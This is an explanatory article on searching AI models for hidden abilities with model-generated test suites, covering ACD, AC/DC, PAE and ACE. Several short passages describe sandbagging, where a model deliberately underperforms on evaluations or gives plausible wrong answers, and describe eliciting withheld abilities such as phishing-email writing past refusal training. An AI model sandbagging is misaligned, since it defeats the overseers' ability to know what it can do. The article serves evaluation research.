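# Searching trained AI models for hidden abilities with generated benchmark suites

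## What a hidden ability is, and why fixed tests miss it

A hidden ability is something a trained AI model can do that its ordinary tests, documentation or usual behaviour do not show. Researchers often call it a latent capability. Hidden abilities exist because developers do not program a large model's skills one by one. They train the model on an enormous body of text, images or video, and people then find out what it can do by trying things, partly before release and partly for months afterwards. (Researchers still dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.) Since about 2022, people have used other models for some of this exploration, since these can write thousands of test questions. A collection of test questions, usually covering many different skills, is called a suite.

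### Models, benchmarks and scores

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Other parts of the system cut text into tokens, pick a token from the scores, place the provider's instructions ahead of the user's message, and filter the output. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat everything around this function, including the wording of the question, as "background conditions". They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and who still has that skill in a badly lit room, though he may make mistakes there.

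A task is a problem and a rule for scoring answers to it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people reuse to compare models. A model's score summarizes its results, usually as the percentage of tasks it got right. The score therefore measures performance, which is what the model did on those tasks under those conditions.

Test conditions, such as the wording of a request, can greatly change a model's score. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 to complete half-finished patterns symmetrically, wording the request in several ways. The best wording beat the worst by 40 percentage points on patterns that formed recognisable shapes, and by 64 on random patterns. A tester who had used only the worst wording would have judged the same model to be far weaker, which is why Wiedemer and colleagues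 call their results a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do.

A single failed task is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some innocent explanations for a failure: an unstable generation, an ambiguous question, or a program that misread the answer's format.

Scores can also be too high. If a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, the model can memorise the answers and do well without having the skill. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study of causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the field's standard datasets. A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability only for questions the model has not seen.

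Benchmark scores also stop distinguishing the best models once they all score near the top, though the models may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts, the full records of models working through such benchmarks, still held information about capability. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use.

However, reading transcripts more closely can't reveal skills that a benchmark never tests, and its builders can only test for skills they think of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the skills that builders overlook "unknown unknowns" and try to find them by having one model invent tasks for another.

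### Four ways for an ability to stay hidden

An ability often stays hidden because nobody has tested for it. Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities one might care about have no benchmark, because benchmarks take so much work to build. More test questions help most in this case, provided they are of new kinds, since adding arithmetic problems will not reveal whether a model can play chess.

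Sometimes a tester has asked for an ability, but the prompt failed to bring it out. Showing the model a few solved examples first, or having it reason step by step, raises performance on many tasks. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers in 2023 got markedly better results by changing only how the software split the input into tokens. More questions in the original format would have produced more failures. In such cases the tester needs elicitation, which means using prompting, repeated attempts, tools or further training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of.

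A model may also withhold an ability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals are visible in the transcript. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI testing, defines sandbagging as selective underperformance on evaluations. Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Asking more questions is not enough to overcome refusals or sandbagging, but further training sometimes is. Open Philanthropy cites experiments in which further training recovered abilities that researchers had locked behind a password.

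Finally, the provider may know about the ability but not have announced it. Open Philanthropy notes that developers have an incentive to play down the risks of their own models. Outsiders with access to the same model can find such an ability with a good suite, but they may only have access to a filtered version, or the model may still be internal. Requiring providers to disclose what they know would help more in this case than adding test questions.

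These situations can look identical to a tester. A score of zero on a new set of tasks is equally consistent with the model lacking the skill, the prompt being clumsy, or the model sandbagging.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

If a score does not settle what a model can do, we need to know what does. Harding and Sharadin first consider two simple answers and reject both.

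One answer is that a model can do something if it has ever done it. But a program that picks tokens at random will eventually produce any answer, and nobody would say it has skills. The other answer, which they think most practitioners hold, is that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. This definition rules out lucky answers and allows for poor prompts, but it still counts coincidences. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

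Their own account, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds an "if". Model M can do X exactly when there is at least one set of background conditions B under which the following holds reliably over many questions: whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of M's output, the output gets X right. As shorthand they say that the model succeeds when it "tries". They mean this thinly, with no claim about a mind behind it, and they offer a behavioural test for it:

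- the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X (24 in place of 23);
- the output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter ("the sum of" in place of the plus sign).

The model under orders to print 57 fails the first half.

A model can withhold an ability it has. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. The model refuses 194 times and writes six convincing emails, a plain success rate of 3%. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the refusals, because the model was not attempting the task, and leaves six successes in six attempts. Six is not many, and they warn against verdicts that rest on a narrow range of attempts. The tester should now change the conditions, with prompts designed to get around refusals or with a little further training. If very little training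 is enough to get the model to write the emails, they count that as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. On this view, training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries and leaves its skill intact.

The account has a known weakness. If refusal training were so perfect that no prompt could make the model write a phishing email, most people would say the ability was gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can also require some action that the model is reasonably likely to perform and that would lead to the result.

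Sandbagging creates a different problem, this time for the behavioural test. A model that always gives the correct sum plus one passes both halves of the test, because its answer changes with the numbers but not with the phrasing. The test then classifies the model as trying to add and failing. Only testing it under other conditions or examining its internal workings would reveal that it can add. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone does not settle why a model answers as it does, and they do not present their test as the only one.

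### Two abilities found after release

Google released Veo 3 in July 2025 as a tool for making video clips. In September, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that it could do many other things. They gave it starting images and written instructions through the public interface, generated 18,384 videos, and checked whether each one solved the problem. Veo 3 could trace the edges of objects, separate an object from its background, and move a red dot through a maze to a green one. On 5×5 mazes it found a legal path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released only months earlier. Nobody had explicitly trained Veo 3 for the basic vision tasks in the study, except for removing noise from images.

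How much of this counts as ability depends on the success rate required. For 62 of the tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues made twelve videos per task, judged the results themselves, and took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin's standard is stricter because it requires reliability. It is also unclear whether the video model solved every task itself, because the interface passes each request through a language model that rewrites it. The team thinks this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check for this on the most important tasks, including mazes and symmetry, they gave the starting image to a language model on its own and found that it could not reliably solve them. A month later, a separate study was published. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) also reported some potential in Veo 3 as a visual reasoner,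 but found that it lost track of targets that were small, partly covered or surrounded by clutter. The maze result looks solid, but the broader claim of visual reasoning seems to have much weaker support.

In the other case, a model carried out the search. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, invent tasks and attempt them itself. It solved one that was a new version of Einstein's riddle, the logic puzzle in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The team could not find this 17-clue version online, which makes memorisation less likely.

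A single riddle is a small finding, and another success reported in the same paper shows how such a finding can be mistaken. The task was to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. No such object exists, because the front view is 7 units high (a triangle of 3 on top of a square of 4) and the side view is 5 units high. GPT-4o answered with a pyramid, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

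### From hand-built collections to tests written by models

The early remedy for narrow benchmarks was to have more people write them. For BIG-bench (2022), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), human experts checked that the problems made sense and supplied a human score for comparison. Other researchers then picked out 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard.

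Researchers again wanted a harder benchmark, so *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced 23 tasks, tested them on strong models, and repeatedly replaced or toughened those that were too easy. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark useful, but it adds difficulty, and a search for unknown abilities needs breadth. The original 204 tasks had that breadth, but they took the work of 450 people.

Language models offered a cheaper source of test questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) lists Perez and others (2022) among the first to prompt a language model to write test questions without giving it a source document. Quality was a concern from the start. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), researchers collected scenarios written by people and by a model, had five crowdworkers rate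 each one, and discarded those that a majority rejected. The crowdworkers' ratings also had problems, so the team also trained GPT-3 to check the scenarios.

Tools have since become much more polished. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released through Anthropic, generates scenarios to measure how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour that the researcher names. But a researcher looking for a hidden ability doesn't know which behaviour to name.

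### The search in five steps

A search can find an ability without being given its name. Suppose a language model can decode the bifid cipher, a pen-and-paper system from about 1901, and no one has noticed. This example and its figures are invented. To encode a message, the sender replaces each letter with its row and column numbers in a 5×5 grid of letters. The sender then writes out all the row numbers, followed by all the column numbers, and reads the line off in pairs, each giving the row and column of a new letter.

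A scientist model, which invents the tests, gets a list of tasks already tried and a request for something new. One of its many proposals is to use old ciphers. It writes a short program that encrypts a sentence with a random grid and keeps the original as the correct answer. The program produces twenty problems, which form a task family, a group of tasks meant to test the same ability.

The subject model, the one under test, attempts each problem five times when asked only to decode it, then five times when told to write out the row and column numbers first.

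**Score.** A program compares each answer with the original sentence, letter by letter. A judge model would grade answers that no simple program can check, such as a poem or a legal argument. The bare request yields 2 correct answers out of 100 and the longer one yields 61, so a tester who tried only the bare request would have missed the ability.

**Confirm.** The score of 61 could still be a false discovery, an ability that appears in the search results but that the model does not have. When the tester changes the grid but not the coded text, the decoded text changes as it should. Rewording the instructions makes no difference. But the sentences were ordinary English, so the model might have worked out a few letters and guessed the rest. With strings of unrelated words, the score drops to 44, so the model can decode the cipher, but less well than the first score suggested.

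The tester publishes the finding with the prompts, the number of attempts and both scores so that others can repeat the work, but keeps some of the problems private. Open Philanthropy recommends this for benchmarks generally, because published questions can end up in training data, and a gap between the public and private scores will reveal the contamination. An antique cipher is harmless enough to publish, but if the search had found an ability to break into computers, the tester would first have to decide whether to publish the suite at all.

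## How a model can invent tests for another model

In February 2025 Lu, Hu and Clune published Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a method that searches for abilities nobody has named in advance. A scientist model writes small test programs, a subject model tries to pass them, and the software keeps the tests that differ enough from earlier ones as starting points for further tests. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did in the main experiment. Lu, Hu and Clune also presented the method as a workshop poster, *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*.

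### The loop

In ACD, a task family is a short Python program with three functions. The first returns the data for two tasks, the second turns that data into instructions for the subject model, and the third scores the answer as 1 or 0. The format is a simplified version of a standard from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The scoring function can check the answer itself or pass it to a judge model, again GPT-4o, with a list of criteria. The scientist model is prompted to use the judge unless code would work better.

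Lu and colleagues start with an archive of only a few trivial task families. The software then repeats the following steps.

```
archive = a few trivial task families

repeat 5,000 times:
    example = a family from the archive that the subject solved
    others  = summaries of ten more families
    family  = scientist writes a new family after seeing these

    repeat up to 5 times:
        results = subject tries the family
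        family  = scientist corrects or adjusts it
        stop if the scientist marks it as finished
    if it is still unfinished: discard it and start again

    rate  = share of the subject's 5 attempts that succeed
    label = "ability" if rate is at least 60%, otherwise "failure"

    neighbours = the 5 most similar families in the archive
    if GPT-4o finds the family "interestingly new" beside them:
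        add the family and its label to the archive
```

In each round, the software samples the archive at random and shows the scientist model one solved family with its full code, plus summaries of the others. The prompt includes instructions to create a different family that might expose a surprising ability or failure and would separate stronger models from weaker ones, and a warning against cramming too many ideas into one task. The scientist model first writes out its reasons, then the family's name, description, the ability it should measure, a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 and the code.

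First drafts of tasks often have faults, so the software runs each one on the subject model and sends the results to the scientist model. The scientist model checks for syntax errors, missing data, ambiguous wording, instructions that give away the answer, and ways to score without doing the task. It can also make the task easier or harder. It doesn't have to remove every failure, because the prompt allows tasks that are too hard for the subject as long as they are valid.

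The subject model reasons step by step before each of its five attempts. Counting three correct answers out of five as an ability is lenient. A model with only a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt will pass about a third of the time, so in a run with thousands of task families, some of the reported abilities will be luck. Failures are also ambiguous. According to the scientist model's prompt, an earlier failure may mean either that the subject couldn't solve the task or that the code was wrong.

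The software finds a family's neighbours using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The text gives the family's name, description, ability, difficulty and a sample instruction, and says whether the subject model succeeded. GPT-4o then compares the new family with its neighbours and answers yes or no to adding it. Because GPT-4o also considers whether the subject succeeded, a task that looks much like an old one can still get in if the subject unexpectedly fails it.

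This method requires running thousands of programs that no person has read. Lu and colleagues run them in containers, isolated environments that block network access and restrict access to the host computer's files. The prompt also forbids the scientist model to use the internet or the file system, and a scan of the generated code found no attempts to do so. These precautions protect the tester's computer from a bad script, but they don't screen the content of the tasks, and a script with harmless code could still contain a dangerous question.

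### One task family from start to finish

In one task family from the main run, GPT-4o had to start with a number and apply a list of operations in order. The numbers and final answer below come from that run, but the code and the faulty first draft are illustrations.

Suppose the scientist model has just seen a solved family about reversing words. It decides to try arithmetic with several steps and writes this program:

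```
class TaskFamily:
    def get_tasks():
        return {
            "1": {"start": 5, "steps": [("add", 3), ("multiply", 2),

("subtract", 4)]},
            "2": {"start": 7, "steps": [("subtract", 2), ("add", 6),

("multiply", 3)]}}

    def get_instructions(t):
        return (f"Start with {t['start']} and apply these in order: "
                f"{t['steps']}. Reply in the form 'Final Value: x'.")

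    def score(t, submission):
        value = t["start"]
        for operation, n in t["steps"]:
            if operation == "add": value += n
            if operation == "subtract": value -= n
            if operation == "multiply": value *= n
        return 1.0 if submission.strip() == str(value) else 0.0
```

The last line has a bug. The instructions require "Final Value: 33" on the second task, but the scoring function accepts only "33", so GPT-4o scores zero even though its answer is correct and in the required format. When the software returns this result, the scientist model can detect the mismatch, correct the line and mark the family as finished. If it missed the bug, the archive would wrongly record a failure by GPT-4o.

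The scoring function computes the correct answer, which is safer than having the scientist model supply one. For the first task, the correct answer is (5 + 3) × 2 − 4 = 12. GPT-4o answered 10, and the archive lists the family as a failure.

Later in the search, the scientist model may see a summary of this family, but not its full code. The software picks the full-code example from families the subject solved, so the search builds mostly on the subject's successes. ACD has no separate step for confirming a finding, so a tester who wanted to know whether GPT-4o really had trouble with such sums would have to change the numbers and run many more of them.

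### Why the search has no target

ACD takes its structure from open-ended search, the study of algorithms meant to keep producing new things. An ordinary search scores every candidate by how close it comes to a goal and keeps the best. This can fail badly when the intermediate steps toward the goal don't resemble it. Novelty search drops the goal and keeps whatever differs most from what it has already found.

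Novelty alone can fill an archive with strange but useless items, so quality-diversity algorithms also ask how good each candidate is compared with others like it. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, use one such algorithm to choose among language models. They record which tasks each model solves, and they measure the distance between two models by how much these records differ. For a model i, the algorithm considers only the models that score better overall, finds the k nearest of them, and averages the distances:

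score(i) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

If no model is better than model i, model i gets an infinite score and always survives. A middling model gets a low score if a better one solves much the same tasks, and a high score if it solves tasks that the better ones fail. An ordinary ranking would discard both kinds of middling model.

The closest ancestor of ACD is Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for games where random play almost never reaches a reward. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, explores from there, and saves anything new. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, programmers had to write rules for what counted as new, such as reaching a new location or arriving there with more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) replaced such rules with GPT-4, which chose the situation to return to, the next action and the discoveries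 worth saving. On a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers, this version solved all 100 test problems, on average 70.8% faster than the next best method, a standard exhaustive search.

In ACD, task families take the place of game situations. The search returns to a solved family, proposes a new one that departs from it, and uses a check by GPT-4o to decide what to save. The lack of a target suits a search for hidden abilities, but it also means the search has no natural end, and a tester can't conclude that the subject knows no chemistry just because the archive has no chemistry tasks.

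The search still depends on someone's judgment of what is interesting. Lu and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing has learned what humans find interesting. That seems reasonable for stories and puzzles, which people often write about. The argument is weaker for abilities nobody has thought of, which are the most important to find, because nobody has written about them.

An archive can also keep growing without becoming much more diverse. In a system that generates recommendations, *QD-Rec* (2026) likewise used a language model to compare each new item with its nearest neighbours. The archive kept growing, but its diversity barely changed after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because new items differed from their neighbours but stayed inside the region the archive already covered. Recommendations are a different problem from testing models, but ACD decides what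 to admit in the same way, so the number of new families is a poor measure of how many different abilities they cover.

### The main run

Lu and colleagues ran the loop for 5,000 generations with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject. GPT-4o also judged novelty and graded the answers that code couldn't check. About one proposal in four entered the archive, for a total of 1,330 new families. The run cost $450, or roughly 10 cents per generation and 34 cents per new family.

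The software then sorted the families by similarity into 25 clusters, and GPT-4o named each one. The largest, with 185 families, mixed creative writing, logic puzzles and computation. Others covered musical notation, legal drafting, jokes, recipes, experiment design and the rules of invented games. Few research teams would have thought to test a language model on all of these. The 1,330 families cost $450, less than a research team would have spent writing them.

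GPT-4o passed every family in four of the clusters: dialogue and social situations, legal texts, metaphors, and recipes. Its worst cluster was advanced mathematics, where it passed 54.8% of families, followed by puzzles at 70.2%. Part of this pattern probably comes from the grading, because a judge that checks answers against a few criteria will accept almost any sensible recipe, while a sum has only one right answer. In a survey described in a later section, human raters generally agreed with the judge, though it was slightly generous.

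Lu and colleagues picked the most striking successes and failures by hand and searched the web to check that GPT-4o hadn't memorised the answers. Several of their examples are still doubtful. One task listed as a failure has three steps: reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word, then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o's answer still contained "Dog", but the second step had already turned "dog" into "Dog", so on a literal reading the third step had nothing to replace and the answer was right.

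Another example comes from a run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist. GPT-4o had to build a cipher out of ten colour words, but the printed answer uses ten animals. The paper presents this as a failure to follow instructions, but the message is encoded without error if the theme was animals. Two of the successes from the same run have similar mismatches. The instructions for one call for a sentence in Lojban, but the answer is in Ithkuil, both invented languages. The instructions for the other describe an alien species named the Resonants, but the answer discusses the Chromavores.

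Each family contains two tasks, so an answer to one task most likely ended up beside the instructions for the other. If the mix-up happened when the paper was put together, the scores may be fine, but the cipher example is not evidence of a failure. If it happened during the run, the judge approved answers to the wrong questions. Anyone relying on an automated discovery should read the task and the full answer before believing the label.

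### Two tests of a weaker model

Lu and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, in two ways. They first gave it the tasks written for GPT-4o, with the same instructions and scoring. It did worse than GPT-4o, especially on problems that needed several steps of reasoning, but the gap was smaller in imaginative writing. They describe its performance as nearly a complete subset of GPT-4o's.

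The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The scientist model had developed these tasks around GPT-4o's successes, so the archive was unlikely to contain tasks that only Llama3-8B could do. The comparison also shows average success in each area, and Llama3-8B could have a lower average yet still solve some tasks that GPT-4o failed. The experiment better supports the more modest claim that an archive from one search can be reused as an ordinary benchmark.

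The second test was a new search, again with GPT-4o as the scientist but with Llama3-8B as the subject, so GPT-4o could adjust the tasks to what Llama3-8B got right and wrong. This search produced 1,395 new families in 27 clusters. Success rates in some of the roughly matching clusters from the two searches were as follows:

| Area | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 70.2% | 28.0% |
| Music | 86.1% | 49.1% |
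| Mathematics | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| Poetry | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| Dialogue | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Programming | 95.0% | 92.1% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because each faced different tasks. Llama3-8B's 92.1% in programming may mean only that the scientist model gave it easier problems. The figures are more useful for comparing areas within one model. Llama3-8B succeeded far more often at writing acceptable poems than at solving puzzles, although the two kinds of task also differ in how easily an answer can be wrong.

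Some of Llama3-8B's failures are easy to verify. One task was to rotate a 3×3 grid of ones and zeros 90 degrees clockwise. The rows were 100, 111 and 001, so the correct answer is 011, 010 and 110. The model answered 110, 011 and 001. This would surprise someone who had seen it write working code, since rotating a small grid is a common programming exercise.

Llama3-8B also attempted a version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle GPT-4o had solved. It placed a certain smoker in the second house, moved the smoker to the first because the Swede lived in the second, then moved the smoker back because the Norwegian lived in the first. It repeated these moves until it reached the length limit for its answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew small models could get stuck this way, but they count the failure as a discovery by the scientist model because GPT-4o's training data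 ended in October 2023, before Meta released Llama3-8B. Using a newer model is a fair way to test whether a search can find things missing from the training data of the model that runs it, though this failure was common enough in older models to appear in that data.

### The automatic report

A tester can't easily read 1,330 task families, so ACD also writes a report on them. For each cluster, the scientist model receives the tasks, answers and success rates. It selects up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures, and explains what they suggest about the subject. It then writes an overall summary of the clusters.

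In an origami task from the report on GPT-4o, the model had to describe the result of folding a square of paper along each diagonal, then in half each way, and unfolding it after every fold. It correctly answered that the paper would still be a square, with creases in the shape of an asterisk that divided it into eight triangles. GPT-4o had a success rate of 100% on this family of tasks. The report calls this surprising because GPT-4o had to work out the shape from words alone.

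Other parts of the report are less reliable. Its abstract refers to the model as GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o. Its list of surprising failures includes a weakness in basic mathematical proofs, yet GPT-4o passed 90.5% of the families in the proofs cluster. The report seems to present a couple of failures as a general limitation. A developer who read only the summary could misjudge where the model was weak.

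Choosing the surprising results was difficult to automate. When Lu and colleagues asked paid raters which results surprised them, the raters marked about 37% of the tasks, far too many to be useful as highlights. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising included trivial successes and missed interesting failures, so the researchers chose the paper's examples themselves.

This helps explain why the researchers became more cautious about replacing people. The 2024 version, *Beyond Benchmarking*, asked whether testers could remove the manual part of evaluation entirely. The 2025 paper recommends that ACD "augment, not replace" existing tests of safety and capability, though the researchers still hope to automate more of the work as the filtering improves. The recommendation also makes sense because ACD's search isn't guaranteed to test any particular dangerous skill, so a developer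 who needs to know about that skill still has to test for it directly.

### Later work on code, reasoning and tools

ACD tests only what a model can do in a single text exchange, in which it reads a question, reasons briefly and answers, all within 1,000 tokens. An ability that needs a web browser, a long calculation or several attempts at repairing a program is unlikely to appear. The models in the study are also out of date. Lu and colleagues named OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, early models trained to reason at length before answering, as promising subjects for later searches, but newer models have since replaced those too. The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about any model people use today.

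AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), by Dai and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI, extends the loop by evolving the models together with the tests. It creates new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding small random changes, and it discards any that produce gibberish. Much as in ACD, the scientist model writes each task as a question, an answer and a Python scoring function, but the software can also extract and run code that the subject writes.

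AC/DC has a more explicit rule for difficulty. It checks what share of the current models pass an existing task, then uses the result to decide whether to have the scientist model write a harder version, an easier version or a new variant. The scientist model must then try to solve its own task, which exposes some errors in the scoring. Finally, the software replaces any task that none of the current models can solve with the older task it came from. This removes many broken tasks, but it also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the current models, which someone testing a much stronger model would want to keep.

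The results show that varied tasks can help to find models with complementary skills, though the main measure is lenient. Dai and colleagues count a benchmark question as covered if at least one model in a group answers it correctly. Averaged over four families of base model, groups of eight covered about 3 percentage points more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had only one try at each question. Compared with a single ordinary model given eight tries, which is a fairer test, the groups' advantage was about 2 points. A user also needs a way to pick the right answer from the eight. When the groups built from Qwen2 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to give a single answer, they scored 9 to 13 points below GPT-4o.

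For reasoning problems, *ProEval* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write new questions in the style of two existing benchmarks, one on school mathematics and the other on questions that require unstated intermediate steps. It then searches for questions that the tested model gets wrong. On the mathematics problems, this targeted search found many more failures than generating questions at random. It covers only these two kinds of question, so it is narrower than ACD's search. *ProEval* also warns that mistakes by the question writer may affect the failure rates. If Gemini gets the answer to its own question wrong, a correct reply can count as a failure, and this is more likely on the hardest questions.

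AI agents act through tools such as web browsers and booking systems, so testing them requires an environment to act in as well as a question and a scoring function. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses real and self-hosted websites. One model proposes tasks from information about a site, the agent attempts them, and another model judges the result. The roles are nearly the same as in ACD, but PAE uses the verdicts as rewards to train the agent, whose success rate on unfamiliar tasks and websites rose by about 50% in relative terms. Because the agent changes during the search, the tasks it solves show what it can learn as well as what it could already do.

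*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) generates the test environments as well. From one online shop with 51 tools, its software made 200 different shop environments with 384 distinct tools between them. Any two environments had very few tools in common. The generated software passed 90.8% of its automatic tests, and the system filtered out environments with faulty tools before building on them. Without that filter, an error in one environment would spread to every environment built from it, and the agent would be blamed for failures caused by broken tools.

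A pilot study shows that a tester can easily generate a varied test suite for agents and then overlook what the tests reveal. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model read an airline's customer service policy and write 90 test conversations. He then planted seven defects in the agent, one at a time, and checked whether the average score fell by more than 10 percentage points, using a statistical test to rule out chance. The suite detected one of the seven, an instruction that made the agent hand every customer over to a human.

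Three of the other six defects were nearly impossible to detect from the average score because they could change it only slightly. One defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Only 12 of the 90 conversations depended on that tool, and the intact agent passed eight of those, so the defect could lower the average by at most 8.9 points. The damage was obvious when Yadav looked only at the 12 relevant conversations. Similarly, one remarkable new skill among 1,330 families would make no visible difference to an overall success rate, so testers have to examine results family by family.

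Yadav's study tested one agent model with its reasoning switched off and ran each conversation only once, so the detection rate may not carry over to other agents. ACD judges whether a task is new mainly by comparing task descriptions, but two very different requests can lead an agent to do exactly the same thing. Yadav proposes, but has not yet tested, sorting tests by what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and whether it refuses or asks a human for help. Software could read this from the record of each run, and the search could then aim for behaviour that had rarely appeared.

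## How to cover a field of abilities on a limited budget

In an untargeted search like the one Lu and colleagues ran, the scientist model chooses what to test, so the search can run for thousands of rounds without reaching the subject a tester cares about. To find out what a model can do in mathematics, a tester needs a list of mathematical abilities and, if the list is long, a way to avoid paying for every test. In 2025 researchers at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, published a method for this called Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE). A scientist model divides a field into abilities and writes tasks for each. The subject model attempts the tasks for some of the abilities, and a statistical model predicts its scores on the others.

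### Dividing up the field

In ACE, the scientist model first names broad areas of the field that don't overlap, such as algebra, or calculus and real analysis. It then lists abilities within each area, such as symmetric polynomials and nested radicals in algebra. The prompt includes the names of all existing abilities, to prevent repeats, and a request for abilities that could reveal surprising successes or failures. Each ability has much the same format as ACD's task families, but with three sample tasks.

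Next, the scientist model writes many more tasks for each ability, over a wide range of difficulty. It also solves each task, and its solution becomes the reference answer. The software uses a further prompt to check whether this answer is correct and complete, and drops the task if the answer fails this check. A judge model later compares the subject model's answer to each remaining task with the reference answer.

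One model writes the question, answers it and checks the answer, so an error it makes consistently can survive all three steps. The Vector Institute team used OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 95 of 100 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Some reference answers to hard tasks are therefore likely to be wrong, and a later section covers the team's inspection of 180 tasks. The list of abilities is also limited to those the scientist model can name, so the team compared it with Wikipedia's list of mathematical skills (also covered later).

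### From descriptions to a map

To predict the score for an untested ability, the software needs a measure of which abilities are related. It turns each ability's name, area and description into an embedding, a list of numbers like those ACD uses to find similar task families. It then uses a technique called t-SNE to reduce each embedding to two coordinates, placing each ability on a flat map. Abilities with similar descriptions usually end up close together.

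The team checked that the embeddings of abilities from the same area were more alike than those from different areas. This confirms that the embeddings reflect the descriptions, but not that a model that does well at one ability will do well at its neighbours. The flat map also adds some distortion. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours close, but the distances between far-apart groups mean little, and it can place two unrelated abilities side by side. The predictor would then treat them as related.

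### Predicting a score nobody has measured

ACE makes its predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every point on the map an expected value and a degree of uncertainty. Before any tests, all abilities have the same expected score and the same uncertainty. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores of two abilities should go together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2l²)

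where d is the distance between the abilities x and x′, s² is the variance before any tests, and l is a length that controls how far one result influences its surroundings. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far off a typical guess would be.)

After some tests, the formulas for an untested ability x are

mean(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

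Here y lists the measured scores, each as a difference from the score expected before testing. K is a table of kernel values for every pair of tested abilities, and kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each tested ability. The term σ² allows for noise, since a model would score slightly differently on another set of tasks for the same ability. I is the identity matrix, which adds that noise only along the diagonal of K. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores. The variance falls from its original value by an amount that depends on how close x is to the tested abilities.

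If we test one ability without noise and set both s and l to 1, the kernel is exp(−d²/2) and the remaining variance is 1 − exp(−d²). The test removes most of the uncertainty at a distance of 0.5, where the remaining variance is 0.22, but almost none at a distance of 2, where it is 0.98.

To turn this into percentages, suppose the expected score at the start is 60%, one unit on the scale is 20 percentage points, and the tested ability scores 90%. The predicted score for the ability at distance 0.5 is then about 86%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The predicted score for the ability at distance 2 is 64%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

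### Choosing the next test

The Vector Institute team compared two rules for deciding which ability to test next. The largest-variance rule, which MacKay proposed in 1992, picks the ability whose score is most uncertain:

next = the x with the largest variance(x)

In the example, it picks the ability at distance 2. The total-variance rule, from Cohn in 1996, takes into account what a test would reveal about the other abilities:

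next = the x that leaves the smallest sum of variance(x′) over all untested abilities x′

The rules can disagree if the tested ability is at position 0 on a line and we add two more untested ones. One is at 2.5, close to the ability at 2, and the other is on its own at −4.

| Position of untested ability | Variance now | Expected fall in total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 1.81 |
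| 2.5 | 0.998 | 1.78 |
| −4 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The largest-variance rule narrowly selects the ability at −4. The total-variance rule selects the one at 2, because testing it also removes most of the uncertainty about its neighbour at 2.5 and a little at 0.5. On a map with many clusters and a small budget, the total-variance rule would test abilities inside the clusters first and leave isolated ones for later.

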